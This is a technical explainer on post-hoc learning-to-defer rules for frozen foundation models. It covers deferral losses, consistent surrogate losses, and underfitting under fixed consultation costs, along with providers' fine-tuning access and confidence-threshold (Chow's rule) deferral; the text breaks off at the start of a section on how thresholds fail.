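# Post-hoc deferral rules for frozen foundation models

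## What a deferral rule does, and why the model underneath is often fixed

A deferral rule determines, for each case, whether an AI model answers or passes the case to a person, such as a radiologist or a content moderator, or to a larger and more expensive model. Researchers study such rules under the name *learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning that grew out of older work on classifiers with a "reject" option. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation at Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out the posts that are easy to judge and human moderators screen the rest. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues) applies the same mathematics to a small model that handles easier inputs and passes harder ones to a large model, which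 saves computation.

Every such system has three parts. The acting model (papers usually write "predictor" or "classifier") answers the cases it keeps. The expert is whoever receives the other cases, with or without special skill. Experts make mistakes too, sometimes more than the model does. The deferral rule, or rejector, is a function that takes the input and returns either "act" or "defer". The deferral rate is the share of cases that go to the expert, and the coverage is the share that stays with the model.

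### The deferral loss

To compare rules, a developer needs one number that counts the model's mistakes, the expert's mistakes and the price of asking. Write $x$ for a case, $y$ for its right answer, $h(x)$ for the model's answer and $m$ for the expert's. Let $r(x)$ be 1 when the rule defers and 0 when the model acts, and let $c$ be the fixed cost of one consultation. The loss on a single case is

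$$(1-r(x))\cdot \mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] \;+\; r(x)\cdot\big(\mathbf{1}[m\neq y] + c\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The deferral loss is the average of this quantity over all cases. Only one of the two terms is ever active: where the model acts, its own error counts, and where the rule defers, the expert's error counts, plus $c$. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, write the objective in the same way, with the cost of the call kept apart from the expert's performance. With several experts the rejector also picks which one to ask, and the loss gains a term for each.

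The cost $c$ is measured in mistakes, so a developer who sets $c = 0.05$ treats twenty consultations as equal to one wrong answer. Much earlier work sets $c$ to zero and counts only the expert's errors. Narasimhan and colleagues object that this makes little sense when the expert is a bigger model, because every call uses extra computation whether or not the answer is right.

For example, suppose the cases fall into two groups that the rule can tell apart, such as two hospitals or two languages, and the loss includes a penalty of 0.05 for consulting the expert.

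| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 60% | 40% |
| Model's error rate | 10% | 30% |
| Expert's error rate | 20% | 5% |
| Loss per case if the model acts | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Loss per case if the rule defers | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The loss is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.18$ if the model handles everything and $0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.19$ if the expert does. A rule that defers only group B has a loss of $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.10$, at a deferral rate of 40%. This cuts the model's loss by almost half without improving either the model or the expert, because they are weak on different groups. The model's excess error is therefore 0.08, the difference between its loss when used alone and the loss of the best arrangement available for comparison. A rule that deferred only group A would have a loss of 0.27, which is worse than having no rule.

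### Abstaining is a different problem

Older work on the reject option does not model an expert or what happens to a case after the classifier declines to answer. Each refusal incurs a constant penalty, so the formula drops the expert's error and keeps only $c$.

In the example, if each refusal carries a penalty of 0.05, declining gives a lower loss than answering in both groups (0.05 against 0.10 and 0.30), so the best abstention rule declines every case, for a loss of 0.05. But someone still has to answer those cases. If the expert from the table does, the real loss is 0.19, which is higher than the loss from using the model without any rule.

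A developer might respond by raising the penalty for a refusal to 0.20, as a rough stand-in for the trouble a refusal causes. The abstention rule then declines only group B, which is the right choice, but only by luck, because the rule's loss doesn't account for the expert. If the expert erred on 40% of group B instead of 5%, deferring a B case would carry a loss of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for using the model's prediction, so the best rule would never defer. The abstention rule would still send group B to the expert, giving an overall loss of 0.24 instead of 0.18.

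*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced the term "learning to defer", makes the same point with a medical case. In the example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. With a reject option, it would decline to classify any of them and leave them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The paper proves that abstention is the special case of deferral in which the expert's loss is the same on every input. Few real experts meet that condition, though a flawless one would.

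A developer can learn an abstention rule from cases and their correct answers, but learning a deferral rule also requires knowing what the expert said, or would have said, on a sample of those cases. Madras and colleagues suggest that the sample need not come from the person who will handle the deferred cases, since different decision-makers tend to err in similar ways, and that crowd workers might supply it. That may hold for routine judgements, but it is harder to believe for a specialist, whose errors are presumably unlike a crowd's.

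### One stage or two

In one-stage training, a developer learns the model and the deferral rule, or rejector, together under a single objective, so the model's weights can adjust to some cases going elsewhere. In two-stage training, also called post-hoc, the model is already trained and stays fixed, and the developer learns only the rejector. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) defines the two terms this way and counts the fixed model as one of the experts the rejector chooses among. Madras and colleagues use "two-stage framework" differently, to describe the order of decisions, with the model first and the human second.

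Both kinds of training are difficult because the deferral loss counts mistakes. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no decision, so the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere, and gradient methods, which train neural networks by following the slope downhill, can't improve the weights. The remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that falls gradually as the score of the better action rises. Cross-entropy is the surrogate used in ordinary classification, and Mozannar and Sontag extended it to deferral.

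A surrogate loss is useful only if minimising it also minimises the true deferral loss, a property called consistency. Mao and colleagues define a surrogate as consistent if, whenever a sequence of predictors drives the surrogate's excess error to zero, the excess error of the true deferral loss also goes to zero. They acknowledge that this definition lets the learner choose among all measurable functions, whereas any actual network offers a much narrower choice. Freezing the model narrows the choice of predictor to one. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the guarantees of two-stage methods as relative to the frozen predictor. These guarantees concern how well the rejector uses the model, whether the model is good or bad.

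### Who can retrain what

One-stage training requires control over the model's weights. The laboratory that builds a model has that control, but most of its customers use the model over the internet, by sending and receiving text. They can change the model only through whatever fine-tuning (further training on their own examples) the provider offers.

OpenAI is phasing out new fine-tuning jobs in three steps, according to its *Deprecations* page. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one. From 2 July, the same applied to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers will no longer be able to create new jobs. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

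Anthropic's models have been open to only limited tuning through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. When AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability, Bedrock was the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models, and Claude 3 Haiku was Anthropic's most compact model. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed no other Claude model, and offered this one in a single region. The other models on the list were Amazon's own Nova and Titan models and Meta's Llama models. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku had already become a legacy model in that region on 10 March 2026, which ruled out new tuning jobs, and it reached its end of life there on 10 September.

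Google is the main exception among the large providers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning as generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash and two lighter models from 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash from 20 November. The entries that launched the Gemini 4 family in October and November cover context lengths, caching and prices in detail but include no tuning option. This is weak evidence about what Google will offer later, since tuning may follow a launch by some months, but for now customers can't fine-tune the strongest Gemini model.

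Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, offers limited fine-tuning of them. In May 2026 it made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, though only to customers it admits. Its schedule also lists training of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as available until at least 14 April 2027, three months past OpenAI's own cut-off. None of these models is a current flagship. OpenAI removes the August 2025 version of GPT-5, the one Microsoft lets customers tune, from its own service on 11 December 2026.

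Even when a provider offers tuning, customers cannot change as much as one-stage training requires. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds a "defer" output to the network and replaces the loss function. Supervised tuning allows neither change, because the customer only uploads examples of inputs and desired outputs, and the provider's procedure handles the training. Google's adapter tuning updates only a relatively small subset of the parameters. Reinforcement tuning is more promising, because Google Cloud lets customers write their own reward function in Python. In principle, a customer could use the negative of the deferral loss, rescaled to fit the permitted range, to reward the model for answering "defer" when it should. This would be one-stage training through a provider's interface, but only for the models on which Google allows reinforcement tuning.

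None of these restrictions apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Users can run any training procedure they can afford, either on their own hardware or through a cloud service. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers both full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, and a cheaper method that adjusts a subset, for models such as Llama 3.1. Microsoft also offers tuning of several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

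Many developers would leave the model unchanged even if they could change it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that 14 used off-the-shelf models with unchanged weights. Two teams said the foundation model already met their needs. Five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for selected enterprise clients, and four of the five combined tuned models with untouched ones. A sample of 20 is too small to establish the true proportion, but the teams' reasons are probably common. Soen and colleagues add that retraining a modern pretrained model can be prohibitively expensive. A deferral rule has to handle a frozen model the same way whether the provider forbids changes, changes cost too much, or nobody saw a need for them.

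### What a developer can see

Being unable to change a model is one limitation, and being unable to look inside it is another. Access comes in roughly three levels.

A developer who holds the weights can read everything the network computes, including the internal activations that precede an answer, and can feed any of it to a rejector. With less access, the developer receives the text and the probability the model gave to each token, or word fragment, in it. These probabilities are a ready-made but imperfect measure of confidence. With the least access, the developer receives only the text. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software library, describes such a case, in which the field for token probabilities is always empty.

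The developer's level of access to the model determines which deferral rules are possible. Madras and colleagues describe a simple post-hoc rule for yes-or-no questions that needs only the model's score between 0 and 1. The rule defers any case whose score falls between two thresholds. With text-only access, the developer doesn't get this score and must either create one, for instance by prompting the model to state its confidence, or train a separate rejector on the inputs.

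The ability to tune a model does not always match these levels. Customers can tune Gemini through Google without seeing its weights. A developer with an open-weight model on a local disk can read every parameter and may still leave them unchanged.

### Inherited models and task-trained ones

"Frozen" covers two situations that papers tend not to distinguish. In one, a developer trains a model on data from the task, then holds it fixed while learning the rejector. This is a task-trained first stage. In the other, the developer takes a general-purpose model that somebody else trained and that has never been trained on this task. This is an inherited model, and it is what a customer of a frontier laboratory usually has.

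Much of the two-stage literature cites inherited models as motivation but then studies models trained for the task. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (2024), for example, describes the two-stage setting as common in practice, with "a fixed, pre-trained predictor", but a few lines later assumes that the predictor was trained by minimising a regression loss in a first stage. The two-stage theorem in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) likewise starts from a first-stage loss with its own bound on classification error. One of the two methods that Narasimhan and colleagues propose uses a model even less like an inherited one. They train it on the task's own sample with a deferral loss at $c = 0$, freeze its label scores, and then fit the rejector for the cost they want. The frozen model has therefore already learned the task,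 from a loss that included the expert's right and wrong answers.

How far the results carry over depends on whether the frozen model was trained on the task. Training on a task moves a model's error towards the lowest that a model of its kind can reach, so the remaining excess is likely to be modest, and the theory can bound it. An inherited model has had no such training, so its distance from the best achievable model is unknown until someone measures it. It may still be excellent, and a frontier model may well beat a small classifier trained on thousands of examples. The two kinds of model also produce different scores. A task-trained classifier gives a probability for each possible label, fitted to how often those labels occur in the data. A language model gives probabilities for the next token, fitted to a large amount of other text, and someone has to convert those into scores for the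 task. Finally, a developer whose task-trained model disappoints can unfreeze it and train it again, which a customer with an inherited model generally cannot do.

In the running example, 0.06 of the 0.10 that remains after the rule defers group B comes from the model's own errors in group A. No rule based only on the group can reduce that part, because the expert does worse than the model on group A. If the model was trained on these cases, 0.06 may be close to the lowest value a model of its size can reach, but there is no reason to presume this if the model is inherited. A two-stage guarantee holds in both cases because it is relative to the frozen model.

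## Training the model and the deferral rule together

One-stage training matters even to developers who cannot use it, because two-stage methods reuse its loss functions and because it is the baseline for measuring what is lost by freezing the model.

### From rejection to deferral

Much of the early work on the reject option trained a classifier first and then rejected the cases whose scores fell close to the decision boundary. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives a simple example in which no such threshold works. The cases lie on a line, and the best available predictor answers "positive" to the right of one point and "negative" to the left of it. The cases worth rejecting are those to the left of a second point. A confidence threshold can only reject a band centred on the first point, so it cannot select exactly those cases. Cortes and colleagues therefore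 trained a predictor and a rejector together, each from its own family of functions, with a constant penalty for each rejection.

They also dismissed treating "reject" as one more class. No training example has "reject" as its correct label, so a classifier would have no natural probability to learn for it. Their own losses covered only problems with two labels, and other researchers who tried to extend them to more labels did not find a consistent loss.

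Madras and colleagues replaced the constant cost with the loss of an actual expert. They trained the system as a mixture of experts, in which a gate gives each case a probability of deferral, and the training loss averages the model's loss and the expert's loss using that probability. Mozannar and Sontag wrote a version for many labels,

$$(1-d(x))\cdot\big(-\log q_y(x)\big) \;+\; d(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}[m\neq y],$$

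where $d(x)$ is the probability of deferral and $q_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. They proved that minimising it does not always minimise the deferral loss. It also failed badly when they trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The model's logarithmic loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's error stayed where it was, so acting was always the cheaper option in training and the system never learned to defer.

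### The "defer" label

Mozannar and Sontag went back to the idea that Cortes and colleagues had dismissed, and supplied the missing probability themselves. For a task with $K$ labels, their network has $K+1$ outputs: a score $g_k(x)$ for each label and a score $g_\perp(x)$ for deferring. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one,

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{g_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{g_j(x)}},$$

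with the sum running over all $K+1$ outputs. The system defers when the "defer" score is at least as high as the best label score.

The next step is to assign each output its deferral loss, which turns deferral into cost-sensitive classification. The right label has a loss of 0, a wrong label has a loss of 1, and deferring has a loss of $c$, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. A good classifier picks the output with the lowest expected loss.

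To train one, Mozannar and Sontag take the softmax cross-entropy and weight each output by how much cheaper it is than the dearest output on that case. Suppose for now that $c=0$. The right label then has weight 1, "defer" has weight 1 if the expert is right, and everything else has weight 0. The loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

This loss is ordinary cross-entropy on examples the expert gets wrong. When the expert is right, the network can lower the loss by raising the probability of either the correct label or deferring.

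To find the solution, average the loss over many cases that look the same to the network. Write $\eta_k(x)$ for the probability that label $k$ is right and $a(x)$ for the probability that the expert is right. The average is $-\sum_k \eta_k \log p_k - a\log p_\perp$. A weighted sum of this kind is smallest when each probability is proportional to its weight, and the weights here add up to $1+a$. So the best outputs are

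$$p_k^*(x)=\frac{\eta_k(x)}{1+a(x)},\qquad p_\perp^*(x)=\frac{a(x)}{1+a(x)}.$$

All the outputs have the same denominator, so the highest one corresponds to the most likely label, or to deferral if the expert is at least as likely to be right. This is the best possible decision when consulting the expert carries no penalty, so the loss is consistent.

In the running example, suppose there are two possible answers and the model always gives the more likely one. In group A, the label probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the expert is right 80% of the time. The ideal outputs are then 0.50 and 0.06 for the two answers and 0.44 for "defer", so the model acts. In group B, the label probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert is right 95% of the time. The ideal outputs are 0.36 and 0.15 for the answers and 0.49 for "defer", so the system defers.

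*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) shows how to turn any consistent loss for ordinary classification, not just cross-entropy, into a consistent loss for deferral. The 2020 loss is one case of this method.

### Estimating how often the expert is right

A hospital may want to know how likely the doctor is to be right on a deferred case, as well as whether to defer it. Rearranging the solution above gives this probability as $a = p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$, which is valid at the exact optimum because $p_\perp$ never exceeds one half there. But a softmax output can take any value between 0 and 1, and an output of 0.6 gives an impossible probability of 1.5.

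Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert on CIFAR-10 who was right 75% of the time on five classes and guessed on the other five. The estimated probability that the expert was correct exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped those values at 1, the average gap between the estimated probability and the expert's actual success rate was still 7.58%. Using $p_\perp$ itself as the estimate gave a much larger gap of 37.15% in a related test.

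Their remedy is to train $K+1$ separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label and one for whether the expert will be right. The one-versus-all loss is

$$\phi(g_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k)+\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\phi(g_\perp)+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\phi(-g_\perp),$$

where $\phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ is small when $z$ is large and positive. Each score now has its own conversion to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-g})$, so the estimate for the expert always lies between 0 and 1. The rule for acting or deferring stays the same, and the loss is also consistent. In the CIFAR-10 simulation the calibration gap fell to 3.01%.

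Verma and Nalisnick also ran an experiment with 10,015 images of skin lesions. The simulated expert was a second network that received information such as the patient's age and was right 74% of the time. The distance between the predicted and true distributions of the expert's error was 8.02 with the one-versus-all loss and 26.72 with the softmax loss. The one-versus-all loss did not reduce accuracy on this task, and it improved accuracy on hate-speech detection and galaxy classification. However, its label probabilities no longer add up to one, so only the top label's probability is usable.

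The softmax loss is consistent despite its flaw, because consistency concerns only the final decision. The flaw matters only if a developer uses the expert's estimated accuracy, for example to apply a different deferral cost.

### What joint training buys

The usual argument for joint training is that a model with limited capacity shouldn't use it on cases the expert handles well. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases, the larger of which the expert classifies perfectly. The model and the rejector can each draw only one flat boundary. A model trained alone must fit both groups with one boundary, and probably separates the labels in neither. If the two are trained together, the rejector can separate the groups and defer the larger one to the expert, so the model only has to fit the smaller one.

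They then generated 200 random problems of this type, each with 1,000 training cases. On average, their method beat training the model and the deferral rule separately by 6.39 percentage points, and it matched a system whose designers knew which group each case belonged to.

However, this result came from a modified loss. The original loss applies the term $-\log p_y$ to every case, including those the expert gets right, so the network has to fit labels it will never need to predict. Mozannar and Sontag multiply that term by a weight $\alpha$ whenever the expert is right. The large gain appeared at $\alpha=0$, which removes the term for those cases. At $\alpha=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, joint training did no better than separate training, even though the experiment was designed to show the benefit of specialisation. Verma and Nalisnick point out that the loss is consistent only at $\alpha=1$. The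 consistent version did beat separate training on photographs, by about one point on average, but part of that gain may come from learning one network instead of two from the same data.

Later losses remove the conflict more neatly. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) introduced one that finds a model and rejector with zero combined error whenever such a pair exists among the available functions. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, developed a broader family and showed that a loss can have this property and ordinary consistency at once. With one expert and no fixed cost, a simple member of the family is

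$$\begin{cases}1-p_y(x) & \text{if the expert is wrong,}\\ 1-\big(p_y(x)+p_\perp(x)\big) & \text{if the expert is right.}\end{cases}$$

In the second case the network can bring the loss to zero by putting all its probability on "defer", so training does not push it to learn the label as well, which specialisation requires. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the construction to several experts.

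A developer who can train the model can also adjust it when the combined system treats groups unequally. In a test on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for a classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert with equal accuracy on both groups. Pairing the two through a separately trained deferral rule raised the gap to 0.449. Joint training alone did not significantly reduce the gap, but a developer who can retrain the classifier could add a fairness constraint.

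### The weights and records it needs

Joint training ties the model to one expert because the specialisation happens in the model's weights. In the example with two groups, the model never learns the larger group, so it cannot take over that group if the expert leaves or gets worse. The developer would have to retrain the model, whereas a two-stage system would need only a new rejector. A change in the deferral cost $c$ would also require retraining the model, since $c$ is part of the training loss.

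The losses above also require a record of whether the expert was right on every training case. Few organisations have an expert's opinion on every case in a large training set, and paying for these opinions can cost more than the deferral rule would save.

Mozannar and Sontag tested a way round this with CIFAR10H, a dataset with about fifty crowd workers' labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. As the expert, they simulated an average annotator, who was right on about 95% of images. They kept the expert's labels for only 5,000 images, while another 50,000 had only correct labels. A separate classifier learned from the small set when the expert tended to err, and its predictions filled in the missing data. The resulting system was right on 96.3% of test images, about one point better than the expert alone. It answered 52% of the images without deferring and was right on 99.2% of those. Expert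 labels for about a tenth of the images were enough here, but the expert was an ordinary person looking at everyday objects. A radiologist's errors may be much harder to predict from a small sample.

The alternative is to use only the expert answers that exist and give them extra weight. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem, in which the experts are fixed and the system also decides whether to acquire additional information for them. If the training records show the result of acquiring information only a quarter of the time, each recorded result must count four times to keep the average correct. The estimated average then fluctuates with the number of results that happen to be available, even if every result is the same. The same applies to an expert who has answered only a quarter of the training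 cases. Filling in the missing answers avoids this noise but introduces the mistakes of the classifier that guesses them.

### How a fixed cost causes underfitting

The derivation so far assumed that consulting the expert is free. With a fixed cost, the dearest output is "defer" on a case that the expert gets wrong, at a price of $1+c$. The training weights measure savings relative to the dearest output, so wrong labels, which cost 1, now have a weight of $c$ instead of zero. Narasimhan and colleagues write the resulting loss as

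$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;c\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\;-\;\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

The middle term falls when the network spreads probability over all the labels, including the wrong ones. The term amounts to label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability away from the right label. Developers often use a little smoothing to keep a network from becoming overconfident. Here the amount of smoothing depends on the price of the expert, which is unrelated to how uncertain the labels are.

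Suppose a task has 100 labels and a fixed cost of 0.5, and that for some input the true label is certain and the expert is wrong. The true label has a weight of 1.5, each of the other 99 labels has a weight of 0.5, and "defer" has a weight of 0, for a total of 51. The optimal probability is therefore $1.5/51\approx 0.029$ for the true label and $0.5/51\approx 0.010$ for each other label. Without the fixed cost, these probabilities would be 1 and 0.

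The true label still ranks first, so the loss remains consistent. But its lead is only 0.02, and a network trained on a limited sample can easily rank another label above it. In general, the lead in such a case is $1/(1+Kc)$, so more labels make the problem worse. With the cost of 0.05 from the running example, the lead would be 0.17 for 100 labels and 0.91 for two.

Narasimhan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. The model was ResNet-8, a small eight-layer image network, and the expert was the larger ResNet-32. They trained the small network from scratch for each of a range of fixed costs between 0 and 1. As the cost rose, the network's accuracy fell substantially, even on the training images, and its predictions became more evenly spread over the labels. The poor training accuracy means the network was underfitting, which rules out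 the more familiar explanation that it had memorised the training images and failed to generalise.

Their analysis simplifies the original loss, as they acknowledge. It uses the same maximum penalty, $1+c$, for every case, whereas Mozannar and Sontag use the largest penalty among the possible outputs for each case. When the expert is right, the largest penalty is 1, for a wrong label, so wrong labels get no weight and the smoothing disappears. When the expert is wrong, the smoothing remains and the worked example is unchanged. The benefit of using a per-case maximum is limited because the model most needs to learn the cases that the expert gets wrong. Even if the expert were right on 90% of cases like the one in the example, the optimal probability for the true label would be only 0.16.

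The one-versus-all loss has the same weakness. Narasimhan and colleagues extended it to a fixed cost $c$ and found that the ideal probability for label $k$ becomes $(\eta_k+c)/(1+c)$. When $c = 0.5$ and the true label is certain, this probability is 1 for the true label and 1/3 for each wrong label, regardless of the number of labels. The true label's lead is much larger than under the softmax loss, but the network still underfitted in their experiments, so a narrow lead probably doesn't fully explain the underfitting.

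### Repairs

To fix this, Narasimhan and colleagues propose a two-stage method that trains with $c=0$ and adds the cost afterwards. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, keep everything in one stage. They observe that the decision to defer depends only on how the expert compares with the most likely label, so the loss needs to adjust for the fixed cost only on that label. In the worked example, this would raise the true label's ideal probability from 0.029 back to 1.

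Nobody knows the likeliest label in advance, so their loss uses whichever label the network currently scores highest. With the softmax version, it is

$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;c\,\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\log\max_{k}p_k(x)\;-\;(1-c)\,\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp(x),$$

where the maximum runs over the labels and leaves out "defer". Liu and colleagues proved that this is consistent, and it improved on the uncorrected losses in their experiments. One possible worry is that the middle term strengthens the network's current favourite even when it is wrong, which must happen often at the start of training. The first term pulls the other way with a larger weight whenever $c$ is below 1.

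Underfitting can return without a fixed cost when there are several experts. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick, 2023) extends both the softmax and the one-versus-all losses by adding a "defer" output for each expert. In the softmax version, every expert who is right on a case adds a term to the loss, so the ideal probability for label $k$ is $\eta_k$ divided by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. With ten experts who are each right 90% of the time, the label probabilities and the gaps between them shrink to a tenth of their original size.

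In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show the consequences on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gradually added simulated dog experts, each of whom was right 85% of the time on its own five species and 75% on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Each addition made the pool of experts more capable, so an ideal system could only have improved. Instead, the classifier got worse and lowered the accuracy of the whole system. The 2024 repair doesn't help, because the smoothing term it removes is already absent when consultation is free.

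The 2026 method, called PiCCE, picks the expert the network scores highest among those who are right on a case. However large the pool, a case adds at most one expert term. Gradient training needs a loss that changes smoothly, and if the method picked from all the experts, the loss would jump when the highest score passed from an expert who is right to one who is wrong. When it passes between two experts who are both right, their scores are equal at the switch, so the loss doesn't jump. The method is consistent and can recover both the label probabilities and the experts' accuracies, and it improved performance with simulated and real experts.

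As Montreuil and colleagues describe it, the method in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates*, also from 2026, instead estimates label probabilities separately from how useful each expert is. That should stop the experts from flattening the label probabilities. But a model that estimates those probabilities accurately on every case is presumably also learning the cases it will hand over, which gives up the specialisation that motivated joint training.

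## The best rule for a fixed model, and when its confidence is enough

Freezing the model leaves the rule as the only part of the deferral loss that a developer can still choose, which makes the best rule easy to derive. Write $e_h(x)$ for the probability that the model answers case $x$ wrongly and $e_m(x)$ for the probability that the expert does. Both are averages over all cases that look like $x$, because the rule has to decide before anyone knows the right answer. The deferral loss then becomes

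$$\mathbb{E}\big[e_h(x)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\big(e_m(x)+c-e_h(x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the error rate of the model working alone, and no rule can change it. The second term adds $e_m(x)+c-e_h(x)$ for each deferred case and nothing for the others. The total is lowest if the rule defers only where this amount is zero or negative, so

$$r^*(x)=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad e_h(x)-e_m(x)\;\ge\;c.$$

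The best rule defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the deferral cost. Mozannar and Sontag proved the case $c=0$. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to any fixed cost, for cascades in which one model passes some cases to another that uses more compute. Soen and colleagues state the rule for any loss, not just a count of mistakes. A hospital that considers a missed tumour ten times as bad as a false alarm can therefore use the same rule with expected harm in place of error probabilities.

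In the running example, the model's error rate minus the expert's is −0.10 in group A and 0.25 in group B. With a deferral cost of 0.05, only group B should be deferred, because only its difference is above 0.05. A wrong decision raises the loss by the difference's distance from this threshold, so mistakes on cases close to it do little harm. The distance is 0.15 per case in group A and 0.20 in group B. The rule that deferred only group A got both groups wrong, which added $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.20=0.17$ to the best loss of 0.10, for a total of 0.27.

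Some organisations have a fixed number of expert hours instead of a price per consultation. They can rank cases by $e_h-e_m$, the expert's advantage, and defer from the top until the hours run out. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, each limit on the deferral rate corresponds to some value of $c$. They compare rules by their deferral curves, which plot accuracy against the deferral rate. The advantage does not depend on $c$, so a developer who has estimated it can adjust to a new price by changing the threshold, without the retraining that one-stage losses require.

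### Chow's rule

The best rule needs an estimate of the expert's error on each case, but many systems use only the model's confidence, usually the highest probability it gives to any answer. They defer when the confidence is below a threshold. This rule is named after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper studied the trade-off between errors and rejections.

It follows from the general rule when deferring has the same expected cost on every case. If the expert's error rate is a constant $e$, the condition $e_h(x)-e\ge c$ becomes

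$$1-e_h(x)\;\le\;1-e-c,$$

and the left side is the probability that the model is right. An expert who errs on 10% of cases of every kind, at a cost of 0.05, gives a threshold of 0.85. A flawless expert gives a threshold of $1-c$, which is also the best rule for a classifier that pays $c$ to abstain. Soen and colleagues use the name "Chow's rule" for the general rule as well, although the name more often refers to the threshold.

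Chow's rule is optimal if the expert's error is constant and the confidence is the true probability that the model is right. No threshold on the score worked in the example from Cortes and colleagues, which violates the second condition because a case's distance from the decision boundary did not track the chance of an error.

### Two cases with the same confidence

Suppose only the expert's error varies between two inputs. The model is 60% confident on both and is right 60% of the time. The expert is right 90% of the time on the first input and 50% on the second, and consulting the expert costs 0.05.

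| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 60% | 60% |
| Expert is right | 90% | 50% |
| Gain from deferring, after the cost | 0.25 | −0.15 |

A confidence threshold treats the two inputs alike, so it defers both or neither. If they are equally common, deferring both gains an average of 0.05 per case, and deferring neither gains nothing. The best rule defers only the first and gains an average of 0.125. Better confidence estimates would not help, because 60% is already correct for both inputs and the missing information is about the expert.

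A confidence threshold can also work when the expert's accuracy varies. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that thresholds on confidence trace the same deferral curve as the best rule if ranking cases by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its lead over the expert. Suppose the model is right on 90%, 70% and 50% of three kinds of case, and the expert on 95%, 90% and 85%. The gain from deferring rises from 0.05 to 0.20 to 0.35 as the model's confidence falls, so a threshold still defers the cases with the most to gain first. This pattern seems likely when the expert is a larger model with similar training, because both are less accurate on the same cases, but the larger model's accuracy falls less. Jitkrittum and colleagues also describe the agreement of the two rankings as necessary, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient.

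They checked the favourable case on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The small model was a network with two hidden units, and the expert was a 56-layer network that made few mistakes. Confidence was competitive with every learned rule they tried.

### Three ways a threshold fails

*Specialist experts.* When an expert is good only on some inputs, a threshold on the model's confidence also defers hard cases where the expert does worse than the model.

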